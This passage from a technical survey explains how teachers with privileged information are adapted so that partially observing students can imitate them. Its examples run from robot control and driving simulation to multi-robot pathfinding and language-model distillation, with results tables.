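$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mu_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid h)}\;Q^\pi(h,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

averaged over the student's runs. $Q^\pi(h,a)$ is the total reward the student can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then carries on by itself. The last factor is the change in the weights that makes $a$ more probable, so actions with a high $Q$ gain the most. The fraction corrects for the fact that the student chose the action.

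The teacher's input is the state $s$, but $Q$ depends only on the history $h$. At the junction, going left has a $Q$ of 0.5 wherever the boxes are, because their location doesn't change the student's history. Looking has a $Q$ of 0.9 once the student has learned to use what it sees. So the teacher learns to look, even though its map already shows the boxes. AggreVaTe lacks this correction because it computes its costs as if the teacher will finish the run.

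Warrington and colleagues prove that an idealised version of A2D converges to the best policy available to the student. The proof assumes that each step can be solved exactly, that copying some teacher would produce this best policy, and that the student's network can represent the policies that result from copying.

On Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, where a student copying an ordinary teacher scored −26.6 and −54, A2D's student reached the best possible student scores of 4 and 2. It needed about as many simulated steps as reinforcement learning takes when nothing is hidden. Reinforcement learning from the student's images didn't reach these scores in the time allowed. The disagreement between teacher and student rose at first, as the teacher began to exploit the full state, and then fell towards zero.

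They also tried a driving scene in the CARLA simulator in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. A hand-written teacher, given the child's position, slows down if there is a child and otherwise drives at the speed limit. A student copying it can't tell the two cases apart until the child appears, which may be too late to stop. A2D's student learned more slowly than that student but avoided the collisions and earned more reward.

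The weak point is estimating $Q$. Training a network to do it is difficult, so the main experiments rely largely on the rewards that followed each action in the recorded runs, and those rewards depend on the true state. When the left corridor is open, going left earns 1, so a teacher that sees the state can learn to go left only then. To show this, Warrington and colleagues built a version of Tiger Door with the goal one step away. The teacher earned 18 by going straight to the goal, and its copy earned −42, the average result of choosing at random between 18 and −102. Using a separate network for $Q$ or moving the goal one cell further away solved the problem. They recommend starting without the extra network and adding it if the teacher keeps earning more than the student.

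### Bringing the teacher back after every update

A teacher can also learn from its own rewards, using the true state, as long as its policy stays close to the student's. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. The teacher drives.
2. A reinforcement learning step improves the teacher.
3. The student trains to match the improved teacher.
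4. The teacher goes back to the student's policy, so that it again acts the same way in all states that look the same to the student.

In one example, a prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and it is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right. The teacher sees where the prize is and always opens the correct door. A student that copies the teacher without seeing the prize opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, although it would average 1 by always opening the left door.

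Suppose both policies start by opening the left door 50% of the time. The larger prize produces a larger update, so the teacher might go up to 60% when the prize is on the left and down to 45% when it is on the right. The student can't distinguish the two cases, so it learns the average, 52.5%. The teacher then restarts from 52.5% in both cases. After enough rounds, the student always opens the left door. If the teacher never restarted from the student's policy, it would end up at 100% when the prize is on the left and 0% when it is on the right, and the student's average would return to 50%.

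The same thing happens at the corridor junction. The teacher shifts towards "left" on some days and "right" on others, and these shifts cancel out when averaged. A shift towards looking first is useful every day, so it remains after averaging.

Li and colleagues prove that, if each step is solved exactly, the student's policy changes just as it would if the student learned directly from rewards. The advantage is that the teacher, which has complete, clean inputs, does the noisy trial-and-error learning, and the student needs only supervised learning.

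A network can't return exactly to an earlier policy, so the method uses two approximations. One penalises the teacher for disagreeing with the student and adjusts the penalty to keep the disagreement near a chosen level. The other, called "clip", stops changing the teacher's probability for an action once it differs from the student's by more than a set ratio, and pulls the teacher back if the two still drift further apart. In most of the robot experiments, the student also learned from rewards.

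Li and colleagues compared their methods with others on 28 simulated control tasks, in which the student received no velocities and often had noise in its other readings. The clip version generally did best, followed by the penalty version and then the asymmetric actor-critic. Methods with a separately trained teacher, including DAgger and ADVISOR, did well on only two of the seven simulated bodies and got worse quickly as the noise increased. A2D also did worse than the new methods, which they attribute to its lack of a step that brings the teacher back towards the student.

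A student that only copied the teacher found the best policy in the two-door games, but on the 28 control tasks it generally did worse than the asymmetric actor-critic, which has no teacher. So changing the teacher wasn't enough by itself on the control tasks. The result was different on 15 memory tasks, mostly card and board games, in which the teacher received the facts the student was supposed to remember. The clip version usually did best on these, and in nearly all of them the student learned only by copying.

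The method failed when the student couldn't remember what it needed. In the hard version of a counting game, both variants of the method did worse than plain reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues had let the teacher get further ahead of the student in the memory tasks, and a student that forgets the counts can't follow that teacher.

### Charging the teacher for being hard to copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever the student would act differently. The teacher solves

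$$\max_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t - \lambda\, D\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ is here the weight of the penalty. This has two effects on the teacher's training. The teacher learns to keep away from states in which the student can't predict its action, and in the states that it does visit, it learns to act more like the student.

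Calculating $D$ at every step would require rendering a camera image each time, which is slow, so a third network, the proxy student, predicts what the student would do from the teacher's inputs. Training cycles through three phases. First, the teacher acts and collects its penalised rewards, with the proxy's predictions used in place of the student's actions. Second, the teacher updates its network. Third, the simulator renders images for a sample of the visited states. On these states, the student trains to match the teacher and the proxy trains to match the student. The three networks share their final layers, and only the teacher's reinforcement learning updates those layers.

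The first test was a maze in which the student couldn't tell the path from deadly lava. An ordinary teacher walked through the maze, and the students that copied it failed. A teacher trained with the penalty learned to walk around the outside of the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

In one of the two harder tasks, a simulated drone with a forward-facing camera has to avoid four pillars. Its teacher is given the pillars' positions, so it doesn't need to point the camera where it is flying. In the other, a robot arm has to open a drawer, and the arm can block the camera's view of the handle. The table gives the students' success rates.

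| Training | Drone | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| COSIL | 30% | 56% |
| Shared final layers, teacher not adapted | 38% | 61% |
| Shared final layers, teacher adapted | 46% | 88% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of adapting the teacher. For the drawer, the difference is 27 points over five training runs, which is unlikely to be chance. (The paper's text and table give different figures for the drawer. The text says 77% for the adapted teacher and 47% for DAgger, but the ranking is the same.) For the drone, the difference is only 8 points over three runs, and results varied by more than that from run to run.

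The drone's behaviour is better evidence that the method works as intended. The angle between the camera's direction and the direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, and the average number of pillars in view rose from 2.6 to 3.5. The reward had no term for either measurement. In the drawer task, some adapted teachers reached for the handle from above or lowered the arm, which kept the handle visible.

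The penalty depends on how much the two policies disagree, not on the consequences of the disagreement. At the junction, a teacher that always picks the open corridor and a student that guesses differ by $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the penalty is $0.69\lambda$. Looking first lowers the reward by 0.1, so the teacher will look only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.14. This threshold would be the same if the wrong corridor ended in a staircase. A2D would account for the staircase, because it evaluates the teacher by the student's reward. In the drawer task, the choice of $\lambda$ mattered only moderately, with success between 77% and 95% for the four values Messikommer and colleagues tried.

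### Hiding the facts from the teacher

Mammadov and colleagues restrict what the teacher can act on, without changing its reward. In RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning), one encoder network turns the teacher's input into a list of numbers, and another does the same with the student's input. A single policy chooses actions from these lists, using the teacher's during training and the student's at deployment, so there is no separate copying stage.

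This works only if the two lists for the same moment are nearly identical. Take $N$ recorded moments, and let $z_i$ be the teacher's list at moment $i$ and $y_i$ the student's. The encoders learn to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,z_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}$$

averaged with the same expression with $z$ and $y$ swapped. The dot product $z_i\cdot y_i$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar lists. The loss is low when each of the teacher's lists is more like its own partner than like the student's lists from other moments. Encoding the position of the boxes would not lower it at the junction, because the student's image is the same wherever they are. A second loss pulls the partners closer together, and a third discourages encoder updates that would change the policy's behaviour.

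The policy then learns from rewards, using the teacher's lists as input. At the junction, these lists no longer show which corridor is blocked, so the policy has to learn that looking is useful.

The rewards must not affect the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed this, the encoders passed on facts that only the teacher had. In Corners, the goal is in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher sees which one. The student's success rate there fell from 100% to 28%, while the teacher still succeeded every time. When the rewards did not affect the encoders, a network trained to predict the goal's corner from the teacher's lists was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess. It could predict the agent's position, which the student also sees, every time.

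The other three tasks hide different information from the student. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to find obstacles. In CollectHealth, it uses a camera to search a room for five boxes, and the score is the share of boxes collected. In QuarterCheetah, it makes the simulated HalfCheetah run while seeing only half of each image. The table shows the students' results, with the adapted teachers' results in brackets.

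| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Penalised teacher (Messikommer and colleagues) | 37% (93%) | 74% (95%) | 49% (93%) | 721 (963) |
| RAIL | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 98% (99%) | 2,510 (2,628) |
| Reward only, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

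In a control experiment, Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the missing information. Students trained with each of the first four methods then matched their teachers or came close, which supports the explanation that missing information causes the failures.

RAIL clearly beats the other ways of using a teacher here, but the evidence for using a teacher at all is weaker. On the two grid tasks, the student did as well learning from rewards alone. RAIL did better in QuarterCheetah, but the student without a teacher was unstable at the usual learning rate and trained at one fifteenth of it, which may explain part of the difference. Mammadov and colleagues also have no proof that the encoders remove everything the student can't see.

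### Restraining a driver by hand

None of these methods applies directly to a teacher made of hand-written rules. Nguyen and colleagues therefore made two groups of changes to the rules of PDM-Lite, which drives cars in the CARLA simulator, and called the result LEAD.

The first change removes things the student can't see. The new teacher ignores cars, pedestrians and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and for cars and pedestrians it also takes account of weather and time of day. The student isn't told the speed limit and only occasionally sees signs, so the teacher drives no faster than the limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

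The second group of changes makes the teacher rely less on exact information. The original teacher brakes when it predicts a collision from other vehicles' exact speeds and accelerations. The new one also brakes when a visible hazard is close, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching cars as larger than they are, which leaves a margin that doesn't depend on predicting their movements exactly.

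They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each teacher. The main measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, so the maximum is 100. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. Each score is an average over three trained students.

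| Set-up | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Restrained teacher, same student | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the student's network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The teacher changes only between the first two rows. The last two rows keep the restrained teacher and change how the student receives its route. Changing the teacher therefore accounts for 11.5 of the 19.6 points gained on the long routes, but only 1.4 of the 5.7 gained on the short ones. One likely reason is that a long route gives the student more chances to commit an infraction, and each infraction multiplies the score by a factor below 1. The best student later reached 62 and 95, but it also had more data, more sensors, and more training towns and weather conditions, so its scores are weak evidence of the teacher's effect.

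All of these students learned by cloning, without querying the teacher about the states they reached. Choosing better demonstrations was enough to raise the score on the long routes by half. The best student still scored 11 points below its teacher on those routes, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute mostly to the usual weaknesses of cloning. They suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

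The experiment introduced all the changes to the teacher together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Some of them affect how cautious the teacher is as much as what information it uses. A teacher that slows down in the rain and keeps larger gaps might be safer to copy even for a student that saw everything, because small copying errors would do less damage.

### What an easier teacher costs

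The restrained driver's own score hardly changed. It stayed at 73 on the long routes of Longest6 v2 and went from 97.0 to 96.8 on the short routes of Bench2Drive. But it completed 93% of the distance on the long routes, compared with 100% for the original, so it must have committed fewer or less serious infractions there. On the short routes, the share completed without any infraction rose from 92.3% to 96.6%.

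Because only the student will be deployed, a weaker teacher is a problem only when it has been restricted more than the student's limits require. In QuarterCheetah, the penalised teacher earned 963, less than half of what an ordinary teacher earned, and its student earned 721. The same student could earn 1,824 without a teacher, so the penalty had ruled out good behaviour that the student was capable of.

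Changing the teacher can also make it slower without lowering its success rate. In Corners, a teacher that knows the goal can walk there in four steps. A teacher that doesn't know the goal can instead walk to a corner and then along the edges, which takes 16 steps on average and never more than 28. With a limit of 60 steps, both succeed 100% of the time. The student doesn't know the goal either, so it needs the 12 extra steps on average under any training method.

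Joint training needs a teacher that can learn, which excludes most planners, and it needs a lot of simulation. Messikommer and colleagues used about 100 million simulated steps each for the maze and drawer tasks. The proxy student reduced rendering in the drawer task, where only 128 of the 4,096 simulated robots produced images, but in the drone task 64 of the 100 did. Li and colleagues used 30 million steps for each control task, and their method ran 10% to 20% slower than the asymmetric actor-critic. The teacher still has to discover useful behaviour, such as looking down the corridors, by trial and error.

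An adapted teacher suits one particular student, so moving the student's camera may mean training the teacher again. A new task can require less retraining. Mammadov and colleagues kept RAIL's encoders from one task and trained only a new policy for another, using the teacher's inputs alone. They tested this in a room with two kinds of object, where the second task was to collect the kind that the first task penalised. The student scored 83%, compared with 84% when they trained everything from scratch for the second task.

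Rewriting a teacher by hand avoids the extra training, but someone has to work out what the student is missing. Nguyen and colleagues found the problem with the route only after they had fixed the teacher. The student steered straight at its target point and ignored the traffic in between, even in clear weather on open roads, so they gave the student more information instead of taking information away from the teacher.

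## Teams of robots copying one planner that sees them all

Nguyen and colleagues helped their student driver by showing it more of its route. In a team, a robot can also get information from the other robots. Suppose the office building now has ten delivery robots. A central planner has each robot's position and destination, and it computes ten paths that never collide. After training, each robot must choose its own moves from what it sees around it and from messages from nearby robots.

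Researchers study this problem as multi-agent pathfinding, which models the building as a grid. At each step, every robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell or swap cells. The usual goal is to minimize the sum of the robots' travel times, which is NP-hard, so exact planners become very slow as teams grow. A student avoids this because each robot chooses only its own move.

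### One late robot

Suppose the planner sends robots A and B east through a narrow doorway, one after the other, and robot C west once both are through. A hesitates for one step, and B has to wait behind it. When C arrives on time, it meets B face to face in the doorway. The planner's runs contain no such scene because its robots are never late. A's mistake has put B and C in an unfamiliar situation, even though neither of them made a mistake.

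Messages can spread the disturbance to more distant robots that cannot see A directly. If A's neighbours describe their surroundings to them, A's delay changes the input to those robots' networks too.

The argument about the first mistake also applies to teams. Suppose each of $M$ robots errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the planner's runs. If their errors are independent, the team stays on the planned paths for $T$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{MT}$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=50$, this probability is 95% for one robot, 61% for ten and 5% for sixty. If any mistake can ruin the run for every robot, the bound on the extra cost grows from $T^2\epsilon$ to $MT^2\epsilon$, up to the maximum of $T$.

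In this worst case, every change in the team's arrangement is unfamiliar to every robot. In practice, a robot at the far end of the building may see no effect of A's delay and carry on as planned. How far an error spreads depends on how crowded the building is and how much the robots rely on exact timing.

### Calling the planner when the team is stuck

*Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Li, Gama and colleagues, 2019) used conflict-based search as the teacher. This planner first finds a path for each robot separately. Where two paths collide, it tries keeping each robot in turn out of the contested cell at that moment, and it continues until it finds the collision-free set of paths with the lowest total travel time. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, it couldn't handle more than 14 robots in crowded settings.

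All the robots run copies of the same student network. Each robot sees obstacles, other robots and the direction of its own goal within about four cells. One part of the network condenses this view into 128 numbers. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between robots, then combines these numbers with those of robots within five cells. The setting $K$ controls how far information travels. With $K=1$ the robots don't communicate, and with $K=3$ each robot receives information from its neighbours and their neighbours. The last part of the network outputs a move in one of four directions or an instruction to wait.

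The student learned from the planner's solutions to 21,000 problems on 20-by-20 grids. Because the student may still steer robots into each other, a safety rule called collision shielding replaces any colliding move with waiting, which can leave two robots waiting for each other forever.

To deal with such deadlocks, Li and colleagues added an "online expert" to the training. After every fourth pass through the data, the program picks 500 training problems at random and lets the student control the robots. A run fails if any robot hasn't reached its goal within three times as many steps as the planner's solution took. For failed runs only, the program then runs the planner from the positions where the robots got stuck and adds its solution to the training data.

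DAgger would have had the planner label every state in every run. Li and colleagues query it less often because each call is slow, and because a team can leave the optimal paths and still finish in good time. Their data include the planner's way out of a jam but, unlike DAgger's, no corrections to the moves that caused it.

Li and colleagues report that the online expert significantly improved results for teams of 4 to 12 robots, but show the size of the gain only in graphs. They also trained students on 10 robots and tested them with 60 on a 50-by-50 grid, which was about as crowded as in training. Even the weakest version, trained without the online expert, brought at least 54 of the 60 robots to their goals in 995 of 1,000 problems. With the online expert, all 60 arrived more often. The students with the online expert also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of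 the gain came from selecting cases where the student had failed.

A policy trained on 10 robots can work for 60 because each robot responds only to its surroundings, which look much the same in both teams if the crowding is similar. Training on larger teams still helps, because their robots get in each other's way more often and so provide more examples of how to resolve conflicts. On problems with 14 robots, students trained on teams of 4 had total travel times 18% above the planner's, compared with 7% for those trained on teams of 12. According to *The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* (Prorok, Blumenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a later network called MAGAT, trained on 10 robots, succeeded in over 80% of problems with 1,000 robots at the same density.

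### DAgger's guarantee for a team

A team can't always copy a central planner, even with unlimited data. In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) analyse the case where the robots act, a central teacher labels every robot's action, and each robot learns from its own observation. The teacher $\mu$ uses all the observations, $\mathbf{o}=(o_1,\dots,o_M)$, but robot $i$ has only $o_i$. The $M$ students can be treated as one large network whose parts are not connected, so DAgger's guarantee applies directly. Lin and colleagues state it as $J(\hat\pi)\le J(\mu)+T\epsilon_N+O(1)$, which sets recoverability $u$ to 1, an optimistic value for robots that can block a corridor for the rest of a run. The student in $\epsilon_N$ is the whole team, so a decision counts as wrong if even one robot differs from the teacher.

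The extra term for lost information comes from a number $c_p$, the "cost of partial observability". Lin and colleagues define it as a lower limit on the team's disagreement with the teacher, for any policies the robots use and data from any round. So $\epsilon_N \ge c_p$, and more rounds cannot bring the guarantee below $J(\mu)+Tc_p+O(1)$. The number $c_p$ is above zero when the teacher assigns a robot different actions in situations that look the same to that robot, and these situations occur often enough.

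Lin and colleagues instead present this expression as an upper bound on the students' cost. This is a mistake, because $\epsilon_N$ may be well above its lower limit, for example if the robots' networks are too small.

The limit can rise quickly with the size of the team. If each robot cannot avoid guessing wrong on 1% of steps, independently of the others, at least one robot disagrees with the teacher on 9.6% of steps in a team of 10 and on 45% in a team of 60. Over 50 steps, the term $Tc_p$ is 4.8 for the team of 10. The actual loss may be smaller, because many disagreements do no harm. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, up to six robots had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without seeing each other's speeds, and the team trained to copy the teacher still matched its reward.

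### What a message adds

Relabelling can't lower $c_p$, just as it couldn't help the single robot at the junction. Messages between robots can lower it because they change what each robot observes. If a robot in the left corridor reports that boxes block the way, a robot at the junction no longer has to average over "left" and "right".

Lin and colleagues prove that messages remove the partial-observability cost if each robot $i$ receives different messages in any two situations that look the same to it but in which the teacher would act differently. Sending every observation to every robot would satisfy this condition, but the robot at the junction needs only one bit.

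The central teacher can't demonstrate what to send. It sees everything already, so it has no reason to talk to itself, just as the delivery robot's planner had no reason to look down the corridors. But the labels for physical actions can also train the messages. Let $m_j$ be the messages that reach robot $j$, including one from robot $i$. Training changes robot $i$'s network to reduce

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\ell\big(\mu_j(\mathbf{o}),\,\pi_j(o_j,m_j)\big)$$

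where $\ell$ measures the disagreement between robot $j$'s action and the teacher's. When $j$ makes a mistake, the program works out how a change in $i$'s message would have made the correct action more likely, and adjusts $i$'s network accordingly.

Lin and colleagues tested this with a "speaker" that sees which of three landmarks is the target and a "listener" that has to go there. Without a message, the listener could only guess. The pair learned a code almost as soon as they began copying the planner. In Li and colleagues' pathfinding experiments, the success rate also fell much faster with team size when the robots couldn't communicate than when they could.

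### Two good plans that don't mix

Even with complete information, robots may fail to coordinate if the planner they copy has several equally good solutions. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a case where two robots must pass each other in a narrow corridor with a single side cell. The red robot goes first in half the demonstrations, and the blue robot goes first in the other half, so each learns to go or wait with equal probability. If they choose independently, they both go and collide a quarter of the time, and both wait another quarter of the time.

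Let $A_i$ be the planner's action for robot $i$, and $X_i$ everything that robot $i$ knows when it acts, messages included. The smallest possible difference between the planner's joint choices and those of robots that choose separately, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\mathrm{TC}(A\mid X)+\sum_i I(A_i;X_{-i}\mid X_i)$$

The sum measures how much the other robots' information, $X_{-i}$, would still reveal about the right action for robot $i$. Messages about the surroundings can reduce it to zero. The first term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the planner's actions depend on one another even when all the robots' information is known. In the corridor it is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and messages describing the corridor cannot lower it. It would be zero if the planner always let the same robot go first and the robots could tell which one that was.

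Vyaltsev and colleagues' method, DMM, keeps the planner and lets the robots agree on a choice. Each robot starts with a random intention, sends it to its neighbours and revises it over several rounds before moving. In the corridor, three networks without this step chose compatible actions about 50% of the time, while DMM did so 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve.

This worked only because, during training, the program often replaced a robot's provisional choice with the planner's. When Vyaltsev and colleagues phased these replacements out completely, the result fell back to about 50%. The replacements probably helped because the planner's choice for one robot reveals which of the two solutions the planner picked, so the other robot learns to fit in with its neighbour's intention. Treating actions as evidence misled the student in the work of Ortega and colleagues, but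 here it is sensible to rely on the neighbour's intention because it helps to settle who goes first.

### Looking for the moves that cost the most

Faster planners have made it possible to train on far more data. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) introduced a student that learns purely by imitation, with no messages between robots. The student is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on about a billion pairs of observations and actions. Its teacher is LaCAM*, a planner that finds a solution quickly and improves it if given more time. Even the smallest version of the student, with 2 million parameters, beat earlier learned methods.

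Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025) then trained this small version further on problems it handled badly, using a method called Delta Data Generation (DDG), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*.

1. The student controls 32 robots on a new map, and the program saves their positions every 16 steps.
2. LaCAM* spends up to two seconds on each saved position to estimate the remaining cost.
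3. The program finds the 16-step interval in which the remaining cost rose the most. If the rise is above a threshold, LaCAM* solves the problem again from the start of that interval, this time for up to ten seconds.
4. The first 32 steps of this better solution go into the training data.

Old demonstrations make up three quarters of each training batch so the student doesn't forget them. Li and colleagues' online expert starts from the final jam, while DDG goes back to a point before the least efficient stretch of the run. DDG also identifies runs that succeed slowly.

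The resulting 2-million-parameter student, MAPF-GPT-DDG, clearly beat the original 85-million-parameter version on mazes and a warehouse map and matched it on two other types of map. Training the larger model took about three times as much computation.

Andreychuk and colleagues also compared DDG with DAgger and with further training on the old data. DDG did best and DAgger did worst. They suggest that clearing a jam takes a whole sequence of correct moves, while their version of DAgger stored only the first move from each solution. To collect the 409,600 examples in one round, DAgger needed 12,800 two-second calls to the planner, while DDG needed 400 ten-second calls. Part of the difference may therefore come from worse labels in the DAgger data. Separate calls could also produce different ways out of the same jam.

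### When more queries don't help

In *Work Smarter Not Harder*, Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tried querying a strong planner. They took ten moments from each of the student's runs, had the planner solve the problem from each one, and added the solutions to the training data. This made no significant difference, even when they took more samples from failed runs.

Changing the collision rule helped far more. Under their rule, CS-PIBT, a high-priority robot passes its priority to whichever robot is in its way. That robot then has to move aside, and passes the priority on in the same way if it is blocked too. A simpler rule just stops robots that are about to collide. With CS-PIBT, a student trained for four minutes outperformed earlier learned methods. Li and colleagues had introduced their online expert to clear deadlocks caused by the simpler rule, so a better rule leaves fewer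 deadlocks for expert queries to fix.

In the most common remaining failure, a robot parked at its goal and blocked another robot's path. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that the parked robot's mistake was arriving too early. The planner had information about all the robots, so it would have kept this one waiting elsewhere while another still had to pass. A student with a view of nine by nine cells often lacks that information, which may be why new labels didn't help. But adding information about other robots' goals within that view didn't help either, so the student may also have been unable to plan that far ahead.

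They also found that the student's success closely followed that of a method without learning, which combined shortest paths with the collision rule. The student may have learned little beyond heading for its goal.

### Learned teams in late 2026

Recent systems still query the planner during training, but combine this with better communication between robots and, increasingly, with rewards. In *Pairwise is Not Enough*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026) kept Li and colleagues' online expert. Once the student solved 80% of its training problems, they added DDG's search for inefficient stretches. Their network, HMAGAT, processes messages from groups of robots together instead of one pair at a time. It has a million parameters and outperformed the 85-million-parameter MAPF-GPT after training on about 1% as much data.

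In *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Suzuki and Okumura (2026) run the planner on cases where the student failed, on the same schedule as Li and colleagues (2019). The planner also looks for shortcuts in up to 30 cases that the student solved slowly. The student then trains on demonstrations from particular types of map and finally learns from rewards. The table shows how often all the robots reached their goals, averaged over six types of map. ReCAT is Suzuki and Okumura's new network.

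| Student | Parameters | Without CS-PIBT | With CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 2 million | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| HMAGAT | 1 million | 37.4% | 80.1% |
| ReCAT, before the last two stages | 121,000 | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Larger ReCAT, after all stages | 782,000 | 85.6% | 94.9% |

The larger ReCAT had trained on four of the six types of map, which gave it an advantage over the two older students. In a separate test on warehouse maps, the small ReCAT's success rate rose from 75.0% to 90.4% after the stage with extra demonstrations, and to 95.2% after the stage with rewards. Suzuki and Okumura don't report results without the queries to the planner, so it isn't clear how much the queries still contribute.

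After imitation, DMM's robots practise on complete problems, with rewards based on how long they take to reach their goals and how often something blocks their moves. This trains them on situations they cause themselves, without a planner to label them. With CS-PIBT and a rule against returning to earlier arrangements, DMM solved 1,598 of 1,600 standard benchmark problems, more than any conventional planner in the comparison.

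Vyaltsev and colleagues also ran a smaller version in mazes with up to 1,048,576 robots, and every robot reached its goal in all 16 runs. Without the student, using shortest paths and the collision rule did not get every robot to its goal in any of these runs, and with a million robots, about 11% fell short. The student had therefore learned to do more than head for its goal, though it still depended on a central program to prevent collisions.

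## Language models copying a teacher that is shown the answer

Many language models also learn by copying a teacher. These students too can reach unfamiliar states, and their teacher can base its choices on information they never see.

### The text so far as a state

When a language model solves a maths problem, the state $s_t$ is the problem $x$ followed by everything the model has already written, $y_{<t}$. An action is the next token (a word or part of one), and its only effect is to lengthen the text. Runs can be very long. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, measured an average of about 18,000 tokens per answer for three Qwen3 models on competition problems.

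Developers call behaviour cloning "supervised fine-tuning" when the student is a language model. The student trains on texts the teacher wrote, but at deployment it continues its own text. If it makes an algebra mistake in line 3, every later line follows from a false equation, and the teacher's texts may contain no similar mistakes.

The teacher is often a larger model that reads the same text as the student, so it is more capable but has no extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, which Siyan Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The teacher's advantage comes from its prompt, which contains a worked solution as well as the problem.

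### Labels for every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher then labels it. At each position, the teacher computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the student trains to bring its own probabilities closer to these. In the notation used so far, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

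where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $z$ is whatever the teacher's prompt contains that the student's doesn't. If the teacher is a larger model reading the same text, $z$ is empty.

This is relabelling, as in DAgger, because the teacher labels states that the student reached. Unlike in DAgger, the student does all the writing from the first round, and each round uses fresh texts instead of adding to the old ones. Labelling also takes little compute, because the teacher only reads the finished text once and never writes a solution.

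To keep training stable, many self-distillation experiments cap each token's contribution to $D$ at 0.05. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, found that the cap removed at least 94% of the positive contributions. The cap can also reverse the effect of a label, because a token's contribution stops changing with the student's probability for that token once it reaches the cap. Nothing then pushes that probability up, but the other tokens' contributions still push it down. The mathematical results below describe the loss without the cap, so they fit these experiments only approximately.

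### DAgger for software agents

A language model agent acts in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the computer's reply becomes part of the state. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in code.

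The teacher takes some of the turns so that labels on a weak student's early runs are still useful. The paper tries two ways of sharing the turns. DAgger-style sampling applies DAgger's shrinking mixing weight $\beta_i$ to whole turns. In AggreVaTe-style sampling, the student takes the first $\kappa$ turns and the teacher finishes the run, with $\kappa$ growing over time. This method borrows only the handover from AggreVaTe and doesn't measure the cost of an action. In both methods, the teacher supplies its own version of every turn, which the student learns to reproduce. Training needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can also be a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

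The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
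| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style sampling | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style sampling | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style sampling beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points in two comparisons. Each lead is about 17 or 18 of the 466 test problems, so either could be chance, though their agreement makes that less likely. The two methods also use different losses, so mixing turns may not explain the whole difference. Mixing seems to help early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 20% of a smaller test set with DAgger-style sampling and 13% with on-policy distillation.

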